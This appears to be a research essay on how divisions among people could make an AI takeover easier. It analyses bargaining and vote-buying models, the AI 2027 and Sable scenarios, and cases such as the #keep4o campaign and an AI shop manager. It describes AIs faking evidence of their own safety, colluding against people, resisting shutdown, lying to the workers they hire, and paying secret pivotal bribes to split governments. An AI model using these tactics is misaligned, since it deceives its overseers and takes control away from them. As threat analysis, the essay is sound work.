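An equal split would give each side 5, but the AI would have no reason to honor it once it was stronger. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer some deal to war but at least one can't trust the other to keep it. People therefore have a reason to attack early, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first. Goldstein thinks sudden jumps in AI capabilities would be especially dangerous, because gradual change leaves more room to renegotiate. Some deals would also shift power, since an AI that accepted an off-switch, for example, would be weaker in every later negotiation.

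Once a war had begun, the two sides might also struggle to limit it. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Human enemies often base such expectations on obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons, and on their ability to retaliate in kind. But an AI may have no cities or civilians of its own to protect, and its data centers may be inside human cities.

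Goldstein mentions human divisions in passing. He suggests that leaders might attack AI systems to distract the public from economic problems, and that a war between humans and AI could start as a civil war in a weak state. But in his calculations, humanity is a single party that either accepts or rejects a deal.

### Consent for almost nothing

An AI might need help from only some factions. For example, it might need two of three countries to leave its data centers running. Dal Bó's *Bribing Voters* (2004) works out how cheaply an outsider can buy a majority. In his example, a developer wants three neighbors to sell a green area they own together. All three would be worse off if they sold, but the developer needs only two votes.

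Suppose each of three factions loses 10 if the AI takes control, and the AI needs two of them to consent. It promises each faction 0.1 for consenting, and another 10 if that faction's consent proves decisive, meaning the AI would have failed without it. The table shows what one faction ends up with.

| Other factions that consent | If this faction refuses | If this faction consents |
|---|---|---|
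| None | 0 | 0.1 |
| One | 0 | −10 + 10.1 = 0.1 |
| Both | −10 | −10 + 0.1 = −9.9 |

In every row, a faction does better by 0.1 if it consents. It doesn't need to guess what the others will do, or even know what the AI has offered them, so the AI can make its offers in secret. All three factions consent, and none of them is decisive, because the AI would still have had the other two if one had refused. The AI gives them 0.3 in total, and each faction is 9.9 worse off than if everyone had refused.

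A single government that bore all the losses would have demanded 30. Even a selfish ruler who could decide for everyone but would personally lose only 10 would have demanded 10. The factions accept less because each can suffer the loss even if it refuses, so refusing protects a faction only when its refusal decides the outcome.

If the factions believe the AI's offer, their division makes the AI more likely to win and easier to predict. A forecaster who knew the terms of the offer but nothing about the factions' politics could expect all three to consent.

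Dal Bó thinks the result may help explain why lobbying can be so profitable. He cites research in which American interest groups received political benefits worth around 10,000 times what they spent. But this is weak evidence for this kind of bribe, because the groups might have received most of those benefits anyway.

### If the factions don't believe the promise

Dal Bó assumes that the briber keeps its promises, and points out that a company lobbying one legislature after another would want a reputation for doing so. An AI that expected permanent control would have less use for such a reputation. Suppose the factions trust it to pay 0.1 immediately but not to pay 10 after it has won. A faction whose consent was decisive would then lose 9.9, so a faction should refuse if it expects exactly one of the others to consent.

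The AI could still win. A faction that expects both others to consent should take the 0.1, because refusing would not change the outcome. So if everyone expects everyone to consent, all three will. The factions could also settle on one consenting and two refusing, in which case the AI fails. The result depends on what the factions expect of each other, as in Che and colleagues' model, so distrust of the AI makes the winner harder to predict.

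More factions make it easier for the AI to exploit this. In the example, a faction that distrusts the AI should consent only if it thinks its chance of being decisive is below 1 percent. With three factions, that faction would have to be almost certain what the other two will do. With 101 factions, of which the AI needs 51, it can be much less certain. If each of the others independently consents with probability 0.65, the chance that exactly 50 of them consent, making the faction decisive, is only about 0.07 percent. A small payment may then outweigh the risk of being the one that lets the AI in.

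Economists have found the same trap in markets. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) considers a monopolist with 100 customers and a possible rival that needs at least 15 of them to operate efficiently. If 86 customers sign contracts to buy only from the monopolist, the rival will stay out. A customer who expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing too, so all may sign without being paid, although all would have been better off if none had.

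The monopolist can also approach customers publicly, one at a time. In an example from Rasmusen and colleagues, it needs signatures from 90 of 100 customers, and keeping the rival out earns it 10 per customer but costs each customer 14. Fully compensating 90 customers would cost 1,260, more than the 1,000 it would earn. But if it fully compensates the first 70, for 980, the other 30 can see that it would now be worth paying for the last 20 signatures. Each expects it to succeed whether or not they sign, so they sign for nothing. An AI could similarly spend heavily on a few early deals so that the remaining factions give up.

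Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston improved this analysis. In their reply, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) stressed that such contracts are normally unprofitable and work only "under certain limited conditions". In the original model, for example, the monopolist fails if the rival can survive on a single customer. Any one customer can then let the rival in by refusing to sign, so each demands compensation for its full loss of 14, while the monopolist gains only 10 from each signature.

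Communication between buyers may also help, depending on what the seller can offer. Landeo and Spier (2009) tested this in an experiment in *Naked Exclusion*. When the seller had to offer all buyers the same terms, letting buyers talk made exclusion less likely and offers more generous. When buyers could talk but the seller could offer them different terms, sellers used divide-and-conquer offers, and exclusion was more likely than under equal terms. Governments may behave differently from people in an experiment, but an AI negotiating privately with each government could offer each one different terms.

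Rivalry among the buyers can protect them. Fumagalli and Motta (2006) show that when the buyers are firms in fierce competition, a firm that doesn't sign can buy more cheaply from the new seller and take business from firms that did. If one firm's orders are enough to bring the new seller in, no firm signs. Rivalry between countries could have the opposite effect if countries that accepted an AI's help grew stronger immediately, while the benefits of refusing came later or went to everyone.

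### What would raise the price

The almost-free takeover depends on the AI being able to tell whose consent was decisive and pay accordingly. Dal Bó (2007) calls this a key condition, and the paper's 2004 draft gives formulas for the price when it fails or when the factions have other protections. With three factions that each lose 10, the formulas give the following prices.

| Situation | Approximate price to the AI |
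|---|---|
| Two consents are enough, and the AI can reward decisive ones | 0 |
| The same, but each consenting faction suffers a separate penalty of 1 | 3 |
| The same, with a penalty of 10 | 30 |
| Two consents are enough, but the AI cannot reward decisive ones differently | 20 |
| All three must consent | 30 |

Paying two factions in full costs 20 and makes success certain. An AI might succeed for less by paying every faction a little. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* uses this idea to explain the success of the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa's bribery. In its example, each of three committee members has a private loss of between 0 and 1 if a proposal passes. Paying each member 8/27, or about 0.89 in total, is enough to pass it, whereas buying two votes outright could cost nearly 2. The smaller bribes work because each member weighs the bribe against their loss multiplied by the chance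 that their vote is decisive, and that chance falls when the others are also likely to accept.

A penalty for consenting works because a faction suffers it whether or not its consent was decisive. Dal Bó has in mind legislators whose voters punish them for supporting a bad law. Governments could create a similar penalty by treaty, as Napoleon's enemies tried when they agreed not to make peace separately. In the example, a reliable penalty of 10 raises the amount the AI must offer to 30, as much as a single government bearing all the losses would demand.

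If the factions believe the AI's pivotal bribes, promising each other to refuse doesn't help unless there is a penalty, because each faction still gains by breaking its word. The penalty also has to come before the AI takes control, and if all three factions consent, nobody may be left to impose it. They could pay deposits in advance, but someone they all trusted would have to hold the money where the AI couldn't get it.

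A committee can also protect itself by changing its voting rule. Dal Bó shows that if any one member can insist on unanimity, the price of bribing the committee rises to 30. If all three members have to agree to the change, the briber needs to pay only one of them 10 to block the change. How many parties an AI would need to win over depends largely on who controls the chips, electricity and weapons. A country that was the only maker of a part the AI needed would have a veto. But if the AI needed only that country's help, it could pay that country 10 and ignore the others.

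The factions might also get better terms if rival AI systems competed to bribe them. Dal Bó finds that a briber can no longer get its way for free if another briber is already competing with it. However, even a small cost of entering the contest could keep a second AI system out.

All of these prices apply only if the factions know what they would lose. A government that thinks it is buying ordinary software will consent in exchange for an ordinary discount, and the AI won't need pivotal bribes at all. The Tlaxcalans made a similar mistake about Cortés. But factions that know exactly what they would lose can still consent, as they do in the first table, because they believe the AI's promise and cannot bind one another to refuse.

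If the factions expect the AI to kill everyone, money can't compensate them. The AI could promise to spare any faction whose consent was decisive, but if all three consented, no faction's consent would be decisive and the AI wouldn't have to spare anyone. A faction that believed the promise would still do slightly better by consenting, provided it could enjoy its small payment before the AI killed everyone. But few governments would stake their survival on such a promise, so this kind of bribe is more plausible when the factions expect to lose power or income.

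### Twenty people and six bullets

Goldstein recalls an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A man with six bullets holds up twenty people. If they all rush him together, each has at most a 30 percent chance of being shot. But if he announces that he will shoot whoever moves first, nobody wants to go first, and he can stop them from making a plan by threatening to shoot any two who talk. Schelling adds that if fourteen of them can force the other six to the front, the gunman may surrender without firing, in which case even the six benefit from having had no choice.

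Goldstein wants to put AI systems in the position of the twenty. He suggests giving them very different designs, so that it is hard for them to coordinate, and making each strongly loyal to a human state. But humanity could also be in that position, facing a single AI that can badly hurt any faction that attacks first but cannot defeat all of them at once. Each faction would then be tempted to free-ride on another's attack.

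The gunman also faces a commitment problem. He may refuse to surrender unless the crowd can promise not to testify against him, but a single witness could break that promise. An AI that wanted peace with humanity would face the same problem. A government can promise not to attack it, but cannot promise that no other government, company or armed group will attack it or build a rival AI.

In the even contest, where each side expects 0.4 from war, people could offer the AI half of everything. The AI gets 0.5 if they keep the deal, but 0.2 if anyone breaks it with a surprise attack. If a single government keeps its word with probability 0.9, the deal is worth 0.47 to the AI, so the AI accepts. With several independent factions, each equally reliable, the chance that all of them keep the deal falls quickly. The deal is worth 0.42 with three factions but slightly less than 0.4 with four, so with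 four the AI prefers war.

People could offer a larger share to make up for the risk, but they would not go above 0.6, because they expect 0.4 from fighting. If they offered 0.6, the AI would accept a deal with six factions and reject one with seven. Division could therefore cause a war that both sides wanted to avoid. This would depend on how reliable the AI thought each faction was, which an outside forecaster would struggle to know.

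The AI might solve this problem by making a separate deal with the strongest faction and helping it police the rest. The AI would then need to trust only that faction's promise, and most people would have had no say in the deal.

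## How two published takeover scenarios use human rivalry

Two works from 2025 describe how an AI might come to control the world. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April, follows an American company and its Chinese rival. The middle part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September, is a story about an AI called Sable. Both scenarios show which human decisions their authors think an AI would depend on, and whether a united humanity would have decided differently. A united humanity means a single government that everyone obeys and that wants people to stay in control. Because the events are invented, they can't show how likely a takeover is.

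### The race in *AI 2027*

In the online edition of AI 2027, the American company OpenBrain has 20 percent of the world's AI computing power in August 2027. China has 10 percent, almost all of it used by one company, DeepCent. Chinese spies stole one of OpenBrain's models in February, and the United States retaliated with cyberattacks. American officials now ask for a plan to strike Chinese data centers, and they would rather widen their lead than negotiate a treaty. Few of them worry about a rogue AI, and those who do mainly fear that it would ally with a foreign enemy, as Cortés allied with Tlaxcala against the Aztecs.

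In September OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. They want to shelve it and go back to an older model, but their evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. After a whistleblower leaks their memo, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in. A committee of company leaders and American officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

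Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. China's leader offers large concessions in return for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders argue to the president that they shouldn't stop while they are winning, and he agrees. Agent-5 fakes evidence of its own safety and becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials. People who refuse to use it lose out to rivals who do.

In 2028 DeepCent's AI works out what Agent-5 is doing. The two have different goals, but they agree to support each other against people. Each tells its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both countries start an arms race run by AI. In 2029 the AIs propose a peace deal in which each country replaces its AI with a new one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to care about everyone but serves the AIs that designed it. Governments let it build factories almost everywhere,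 and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

| Step | What it relies on | Would a united humanity have blocked it? |
|---|---|---|
| The committee keeps using Agent-4 | rivalry between states | Probably, since a pause would not have handed the lead to anyone |
| The president refuses a pause | rivalry between states | Yes, since it would have had nobody to race |
| Agent-5 gets more freedom | rivalry, and ignorance of the contest | Perhaps, but false evidence can fool one government too |
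| Officials come to depend on Agent-5 | unwitting helpers who compete with each other | Perhaps, but its advice would still be useful |
| Both countries let AI run an arms race | rivalry, and ignorance of the AIs' agreement | Yes, since it would have had no enemy to arm against |
| Both countries adopt Consensus-1 | ignorance of the contest | No, since this is something people do together |
| Governments let it expand | unwitting helpers, and ignorance of the contest | No, since by then it could overpower everyone |

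Humanity would probably have prevented the takeover in *AI 2027* if it had united in time. *AI 2027* calls December 2027 probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control. Later cooperation makes things worse, because Consensus-1, an AI with no rival, replaces two AIs that might have fought each other.

Agent-5 also doesn't have to be especially persuasive to win the officials' trust, because they already want to beat China and it promises to help them do it. According to an appendix, the story would still make sense if Agent-5 had only the political skills of a typical corporate lobbyist.

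*AI 2027* has a second ending, in which the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, so the two endings diverge over two members' votes. If each of the ten members independently had a 60 percent chance of voting to continue, a majority would vote to continue 63 percent of the time and to slow down 17 percent of the time. Even a forecaster who knew how every member leaned could easily have predicted the wrong result.

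In this ending, people keep control even though the United States and China still fail to agree on a pause. Humanity doesn't have to unite, because a small majority on the committee that controls the leading company is enough. But control then belongs to that committee, which by this point has 10 to 20 members. Most people have little more say over the future than they would have had under a benevolent AI.

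### Sable's helpers and rivals

The Sable story relies more on companies than on states. SuperSummary's study guide *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes how a company called Galvanic trains Sable in the near future. Sable works through human go-betweens, lobbyists and criminal groups, and sabotages rival AI companies. Books That Slay's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies Summary and Analysis* adds that Sable regards rival AI projects as its main threat, and that people don't realize a pandemic is an attack.

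Galvanic continues despite warning signs, partly because of its competitors. In an online note to the book, *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the most reckless company matters most, however careful the others are. If humanity had been united, it could have stopped all the companies.

But competition between companies also endangers Sable, because one of them might build an AI with different goals and similar abilities. If a united humanity put all its researchers into a single project, Sable would have no rival AI. Unity would help people only if they used it to stop the project or make it much safer.

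It is less clear that unity would have stopped Sable from finding helpers. A united humanity would have no criminal groups for Sable to recruit, but people could still take instructions from what they believed was an ordinary employer. A single government might handle the pandemic better and still not suspect that an AI had caused it. So these later steps depend more on people not knowing that they are in a contest with an AI than on their disagreements.

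Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity has already lost by then. Another of their notes, *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, calls Galvanic's decision to continue "in a sense, the point of no return". In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, they doubt that even a huge effort to improve the world's defenses would help much against a hostile AI smarter than people. They deliberately kept Sable relatively unintelligent for as long as possible, so it needs human helpers more. If they are right, the helpers affect how the takeover unfolds but not its outcome.

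Critics doubt that the book proves this. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* calls its argument urgent but poorly developed. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* says that roughly the first two thirds of the book repeat a story told mostly between 2005 and 2008, in which an AI improves itself extremely quickly. If an AI improved more slowly, it would need people's cooperation for longer, and their rivalries would have more time to affect the result.

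### Whether unity would be enough

Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of humanity even if everyone fought them together. He assumes that each system is only about as capable as a skilled person working remotely. Training the first one would take so much computing power that its owner could then use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. There would be over 100 times as many copies as people in the American armed forces, and they would equal roughly 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers.

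Many of Karnofsky's examples require humans to be divided, although his conclusion doesn't. He imagines AI systems recruiting people through deception, threats or promises of good treatment after the takeover. These people could buy property and rent servers for the AI systems, and the authorities might not notice because the property would officially belong to humans. A government might also make a deal to protect the AI systems. Most of these plans would fail if everyone knew about the contest and was on the same side. The AI systems could also pretend to work for a company while using its computers for themselves. That plan could work even if humans were united, as long as people didn't know what the AI systems were doing.

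A united humanity might also refuse to run hundreds of millions of AI workers it didn't trust. Karnofsky makes a good case that this many AIs could win once they existed, but his numbers don't show that a united humanity that understood the danger would create them.

If the most capable AI systems could defeat even a united humanity, division would decide the outcome only in a middle range of AI capability. Suppose an AI is s times as strong as a united humanity and its win probability is s/(1 + s), as in a single battle with R = 1 in Park and Tegmark's model. If division cuts humanity's effective strength to a third, the AI's win probability rises to 3s/(1 + 3s).

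| AI's strength, s | Win probability, united humanity | Win probability, divided humanity | Effect of division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.997 | 0.007 |

Division matters most when s is 1/√3, or about 0.58. At that point the AI's two win probabilities add up to one, so division makes the winner harder to predict if the AI is weaker than that and easier if it is stronger. The factor of three is invented, but the same pattern holds for any factor k, with the turning point at 1/√k.

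An AI might pass through this middle range quickly or stay in it for years. Building weapons takes factories, materials and testing as well as intelligence. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from initial design to large-scale production. An AI that needed only a tenth of that time would still depend for eighteen months on people who could refuse to help. In *AI 2027*, people pay for the factories and help build them because each country is afraid of the other.

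### When an AI would risk it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that classic arguments about AI risk assume a takeover would be very easy. If an AI is almost certain to succeed and can choose among many methods, even a slight preference for having power may be enough to make it try. If success is less certain, Carlsmith lists other factors the AI would have to weigh: its chance of success, how much it would gain, how bad failure would be, how well it could do without a takeover, and how strongly it objects to things like lying and killing. It must also care about results far enough ahead to benefit from a takeover, since an AI that has five minutes to fetch a coffee gains nothing from a plan that takes a month.

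Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and continued work for people at 40. It should try only if its chance of success is above 0.4. If human division raises that chance from 0.3 to 0.5, the AI will go from not trying to trying, and the chance of a successful takeover will rise from 0 to 0.5. If division instead raises the AI's chance of success from 0.98 to 0.99, it changes almost nothing, because the AI would try either way.

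People could deter such an AI by making failure worse for it. If it valued failure at −100 instead of 0, it would need a better than 0.7 chance of success, and human division would no longer be enough to make it try. But a threat to delete it everywhere would work only if every country that could run it agreed to delete it.

Rivalry can also give an AI more ways to gain power. Carlsmith thinks that even imperfect training against deception or violence could be enough to prevent a takeover if the AI had few routes to one. In *AI 2027*, both militaries want their AIs to build weapons, so the AIs can get an army without disobeying orders, though they do have to lie about the enemy. A united humanity would have less reason to build an army.

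### Would the AI systems be united?

Matthew Barnett, a critic of takeover arguments, doubts that AI systems would all be on the same side. Different companies will train them and adapt them for different work, and even copies of one AI might put their own interests first. He also notes that a single person, country or business rarely holds more than 80 percent of the power among its peers. If AI systems are as divided as people, a war might involve mixed coalitions, such as Americans and their AIs against Chinese people and theirs. It would then be unclear what it means for humanity or AI to win.

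Barnett also thinks AI systems would usually have better options than a costly and risky war. An AI strong enough to defeat people easily would have little to fear from them and could get rich by trading under human laws instead. He has put the chance of a catastrophic takeover in the next fifty years at perhaps 10 percent.

Critics have pointed out that groups often obey laws only until they have enough power to overturn them, as Sulla did in ancient Rome. A balance of power among AI systems might also fail to protect people if some attacks are much easier to carry out than to stop. Karnofsky argues that it doesn't matter how many companies and governments have AI if all their systems would join forces against people.

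*AI 2027* suggests how two AI systems with different goals might keep an agreement. Once they knew how to control the goals of a new AI, they could design one to enforce the agreement and let it gradually replace them both. If one side broke the agreement when 30 percent of its computers were running the new AI, it would have to fight that 30 percent as well as all of the other side's computers. This would address the commitment problem that Goldstein thinks could lead to war, and governments have no similar method today.

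*AI 2027 Response* accepts that the American and Chinese AIs would have reasons to cooperate but doubts that they could enforce an agreement. If one AI were several months ahead, it might be intelligent enough to outwit the other easily. The weaker AI would still have leverage, because it could do great damage or reveal what the stronger AI was doing. In the story, DeepCent's AI is the only one that really understands what Agent-5 is doing, and it could have told the Chinese government, but it makes a separate deal with Agent-5 instead. A united humanity with one AI would not have had this possible informant, so in this respect division gives people an extra chance.

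Barnett replies that AI systems would gradually get better at coordinating, so people would see power concentrating and could act before it went too far. In *AI 2027* they have little time to do so, because Agent-4 appears in September 2027 and the two AIs are working together sometime in 2028. Much of this disagreement is therefore about speed, and someone who expects slow progress has good reason to agree with Barnett.

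Copies of one AI are more likely to be united than systems from rival companies. *AI 2027* says that individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, because that happens all the time in their work, while the group as a whole tries to preserve itself. But this unity depends on communication. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain locks the copies' shared memory, so they have to write to each other in English. Researchers then question isolated older copies, which all claim that their work is too complicated to explain but contradict each other when asked for details. The lies exposed by isolating the copies give OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down, even though people are still divided among themselves.

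### A scenario with more rivals

Kokotajlo now regards that shutdown as a flaw, because Agent-4 would probably have resisted. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), published by his organization, explores this possibility. Three American companies are within a month of each other in AI development, and one of them has a trustworthy AI called Elara-3. Agent-4 sees that OpenBrain may shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal it and forms an alliance with DeepCent's AI. Later it offers its services to dozens of governments that fear American domination.

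The United States threatens to expel the diplomats of any country that runs Agent-4 and to restrict that country's trade. It also sets aside 15 percent of its AI computing power for countries that accept inspections. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse and start using Agent-4. Governments that hope to unite others against a dangerous AI would have to persuade countries like these that the AI threatens them more than the United States does.

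The hostile AIs still put their chance of a takeover at only 10 percent, and much of that depends on turning people against each other. When an Iranian attack on a data center fails to start a world war, the AIs negotiate with Elara-3. They get three quarters of outer space and leave Earth alone, and Elara-3 keeps the other quarter for the United States and its allies. A forecast limited to human victory or AI victory would leave out this outcome.

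The deal is also very generous to the weaker side. If Elara-3's side had a 90 percent chance of winning, then under Goldstein's model it should have accepted a quarter only if war would destroy more than 72 percent of what was at stake. In the scenario, Elara-3 agrees because it wants to avoid deaths and, like the people it represents, prefers a smaller share to the risk of losing everything.

The scenario's main author thinks competition makes each company less willing to slow down, but also leads companies to release powerful AI sooner, so the public learns what it can do. In the story, a company's AI causes four deaths in a hospital, and public anger makes the government more willing to act when the warning about Agent-4 is leaked. One reader objected that people would soon forget such an accident. Having more companies also raises both the chance that at least one builds a trustworthy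 AI and the chance that at least one builds a dangerous one.

The author admits that the deal could have collapsed into a world war and doesn't know which outcome was more likely. He chose the version in which the deal holds largely because it was easier to model. Other scenario writers probably make similar choices, so a smooth chain of events in a scenario isn't a sign that real events would be predictable.

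The AI Futures Project considered 2027 the single most likely year for superhuman AI, but it was not the team's median forecast. In July 2025 the team added 1.5 years to AI 2027's median date for an AI that can do any coding task as well as a leading company's best engineer. The 2026 scenario's main author thinks much the same events could happen in 2030 or 2035, because they depend more on how fast AI improves once it approaches human ability than on the date. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise think extra time would matter only if people used it to change course.

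People have also acted out such conflicts in tabletop exercises, where participants play governments, companies and AI systems. Kokotajlo says the 2026 scenario's rapid upheaval and treaty feel too fast and too optimistic to him, but that such things happen "quite often" in the exercises his organization runs. He gives no figure and doesn't say which side usually ends up in control.

To measure the effect of division, an organizer could run the same exercise many times, with the human players acting as one government in half the games and as rivals in the rest. If the AI side won 60 percent of games against united players and 80 percent against divided ones, the organizer would need about 80 games of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. But the people playing the AI would not be superhuman, so we would learn more about how governments treat each other than about whether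 they could win.

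## People who take an AI system's side

The AI systems in those scenarios get much of their help from people who have their own aims or don't know who they are helping. Such people already exist, though none of those described here was helping an AI seize power. Some are attached to an AI system, some depend on one for their work, and some are convinced that AI should succeed humanity. Others do paid jobs for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and a few have dealt with an AI that hid that it was an AI. An AI seeking collaborators could find them in any of these groups.

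### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to it. Within hours, thousands of people were posting petitions and testimonials, according to *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026). One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Altman restored GPT-4o within days, but only for paying subscribers.

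GPT-4o lasted another six months. On January 29, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13, and this time it went ahead. It said its newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that people had missed, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the retirement the "unethical liquidation of a sophisticated cognitive asset". PiunikaWeb (2026) reported plans for street protests in San Francisco and other cities. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users who started building their own versions of the model.

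Waiting had probably made the second removal easier for OpenAI. By then it had adjusted its newer models to suit the people who complained, and most users had moved to those models. If the AI were dangerous, a company might not be able to wait six months. In *AI 2027*, people have only about three months to stop Agent-4.

Nothing in these events shows that GPT-4o sought anyone's support. Lai and Wu studied public posts, not what the model told people in private. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, so the company knew the model could please people more than was good for them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. An unsafe model could gain defenders in this way even if neither it nor its developer intended that.

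### Who objected, and why

For every hundred million users, 0.1 percent is 100,000 people a day. If OpenAI counted everyone who used ChatGPT, that percentage understates GPT-4o's appeal, because only subscribers could choose it.

Far fewer people campaigned. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 through March 2026. They came from 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten each. Lai's smaller sample contains 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts over nine days in August 2025. Neither study can show how many people objected, because many of them will have posted nothing and a hashtag attracts the most committed.

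Both studies found that attachment was the most common motive, but not the only one. Lai and a second coder found attachment in 27 percent of posts and dependence on the model for work in 13 percent, with 6 percent expressing both. Wu used an AI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain. Among the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31 percent its style or the quality of its answers, 29 percent users' rights, and 28 percent the lack of an equal replacement. A post could count under two reasons. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* suggests that the campaign was a grief reaction rather than a rational judgment about lost capabilities. That explanation fits many posts, but it leaves out people who had built their work around the model or thought OpenAI had treated paying customers badly.

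The way OpenAI removed the model may also have added to the protest. In Lai's sample, 28 percent of posts that mentioned a loss of choice also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15 percent of other posts. Among the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed", the share was 52 percent. Expressions of grief showed no similar increase. These are correlations, and 31 posts is a very small sample, but they suggest that people may defend an AI more fiercely if its owner removes it suddenly, as an emergency shutdown would require, and without asking them.

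### Dependence, conviction, pay and deception

One of the people Lai quotes called GPT-4o a partner in a creative business and said losing it without notice was a huge blow. Someone who depends on an AI in this way might accept any replacement that did the job, whereas people who are attached to an AI want that particular model. Lai also cites a user who said, in effect, that a companion named Rui would no longer be Rui on another model. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, organizations whose work relies on an older model can keep using it for a limited time while they adapt. That works for an orderly retirement, but if a hospital relied on an AI that turned out to be dangerous, its managers might resist a shutdown even though they no longer trusted the AI, because patients could die before a replacement was ready.

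Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains AI by trial and error, supports AI for reasons of principle. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession is inevitable, meaning that AI systems or technologically augmented humans will take over from people as they are now. His argument has four steps:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a unified point of view, and people don't agree on how the world should be run.
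2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton therefore treats human division as a reason to be confident about the outcome. But governments that disagree about how to run the world can still agree on a single limit, as in the treaty Yudkowsky and Soares propose. Sutton's forecast is also so broad that it would come true even if augmented humans kept control of every AI, and it has no deadline.

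Patel accepted all four steps but wanted to know what kind of change was coming. He said a Russian in the 1900s might have had good reason to want the tsar gone and still have wanted to know what would come next. Sutton replied that people should seek voluntary rather than imposed change, so he isn't arguing for a takeover by force, but his advice could still help an AI that was planning one. Hemmadi (2025) reports that Sutton attributed calls for pauses, safety requirements and limits on computing power to fear. In a talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued that people should not resist the rise of AI and that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. Faggella, who also takes succession seriously, interviewed Sutton in *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, part of a podcast series that asks researchers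 and policymakers what would make a worthy successor to humanity.

People who work for an AI agent don't need to share any such belief. A website called RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, lets agents advertise tasks and pay people to do them. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports the site's claim that more than 776,000 people have signed up. Agents seem to offer much less work than that number suggests. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 listings on one day in February and found that 99 had arrived through software channels instead of the ordinary web page. People can use those channels too, so the 99 may not all have come from AI agents. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found 779 genuine task listings on May 31, of which 72 were labeled as posted by an agent or bot.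 Nobody had verified the labels, and the 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names.

However, many people were willing to do the work. The February listings drew 50,953 applications for 12,049 places. Many applicants would not have known who was hiring, because 300 of the 303 listings described the poster as human, including all 99 that came through software. Someone can therefore work for an AI while believing that the employer is a person.

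A clearer example of hiring is Luna, an AI agent that Andon Labs has put in charge of a San Francisco shop as an experiment. According to Fortune (2026), Luna hired two full-time workers, though Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. Andon Labs said Luna did not tell applicants it was an AI, according to AI Directory. The OECD incident entry *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) adds that Luna lied about its actions in the store, but this is weak evidence because an AI wrote the entry's summary. The shop workers weren't helping Luna against anyone, but the same concealment from applicants would be more serious if the job were to install equipment in a data center.

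### How far a conversation can move people

An AI could also try to win people over by argument. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with an AI or a person arguing for the position, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

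Compared with the control group, the AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points, and randomly chosen people moved them by 5. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8, although they had helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Among participants who started out opposed, 48 percent were in favor after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the groups of humans.

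The AI systems seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. Their messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

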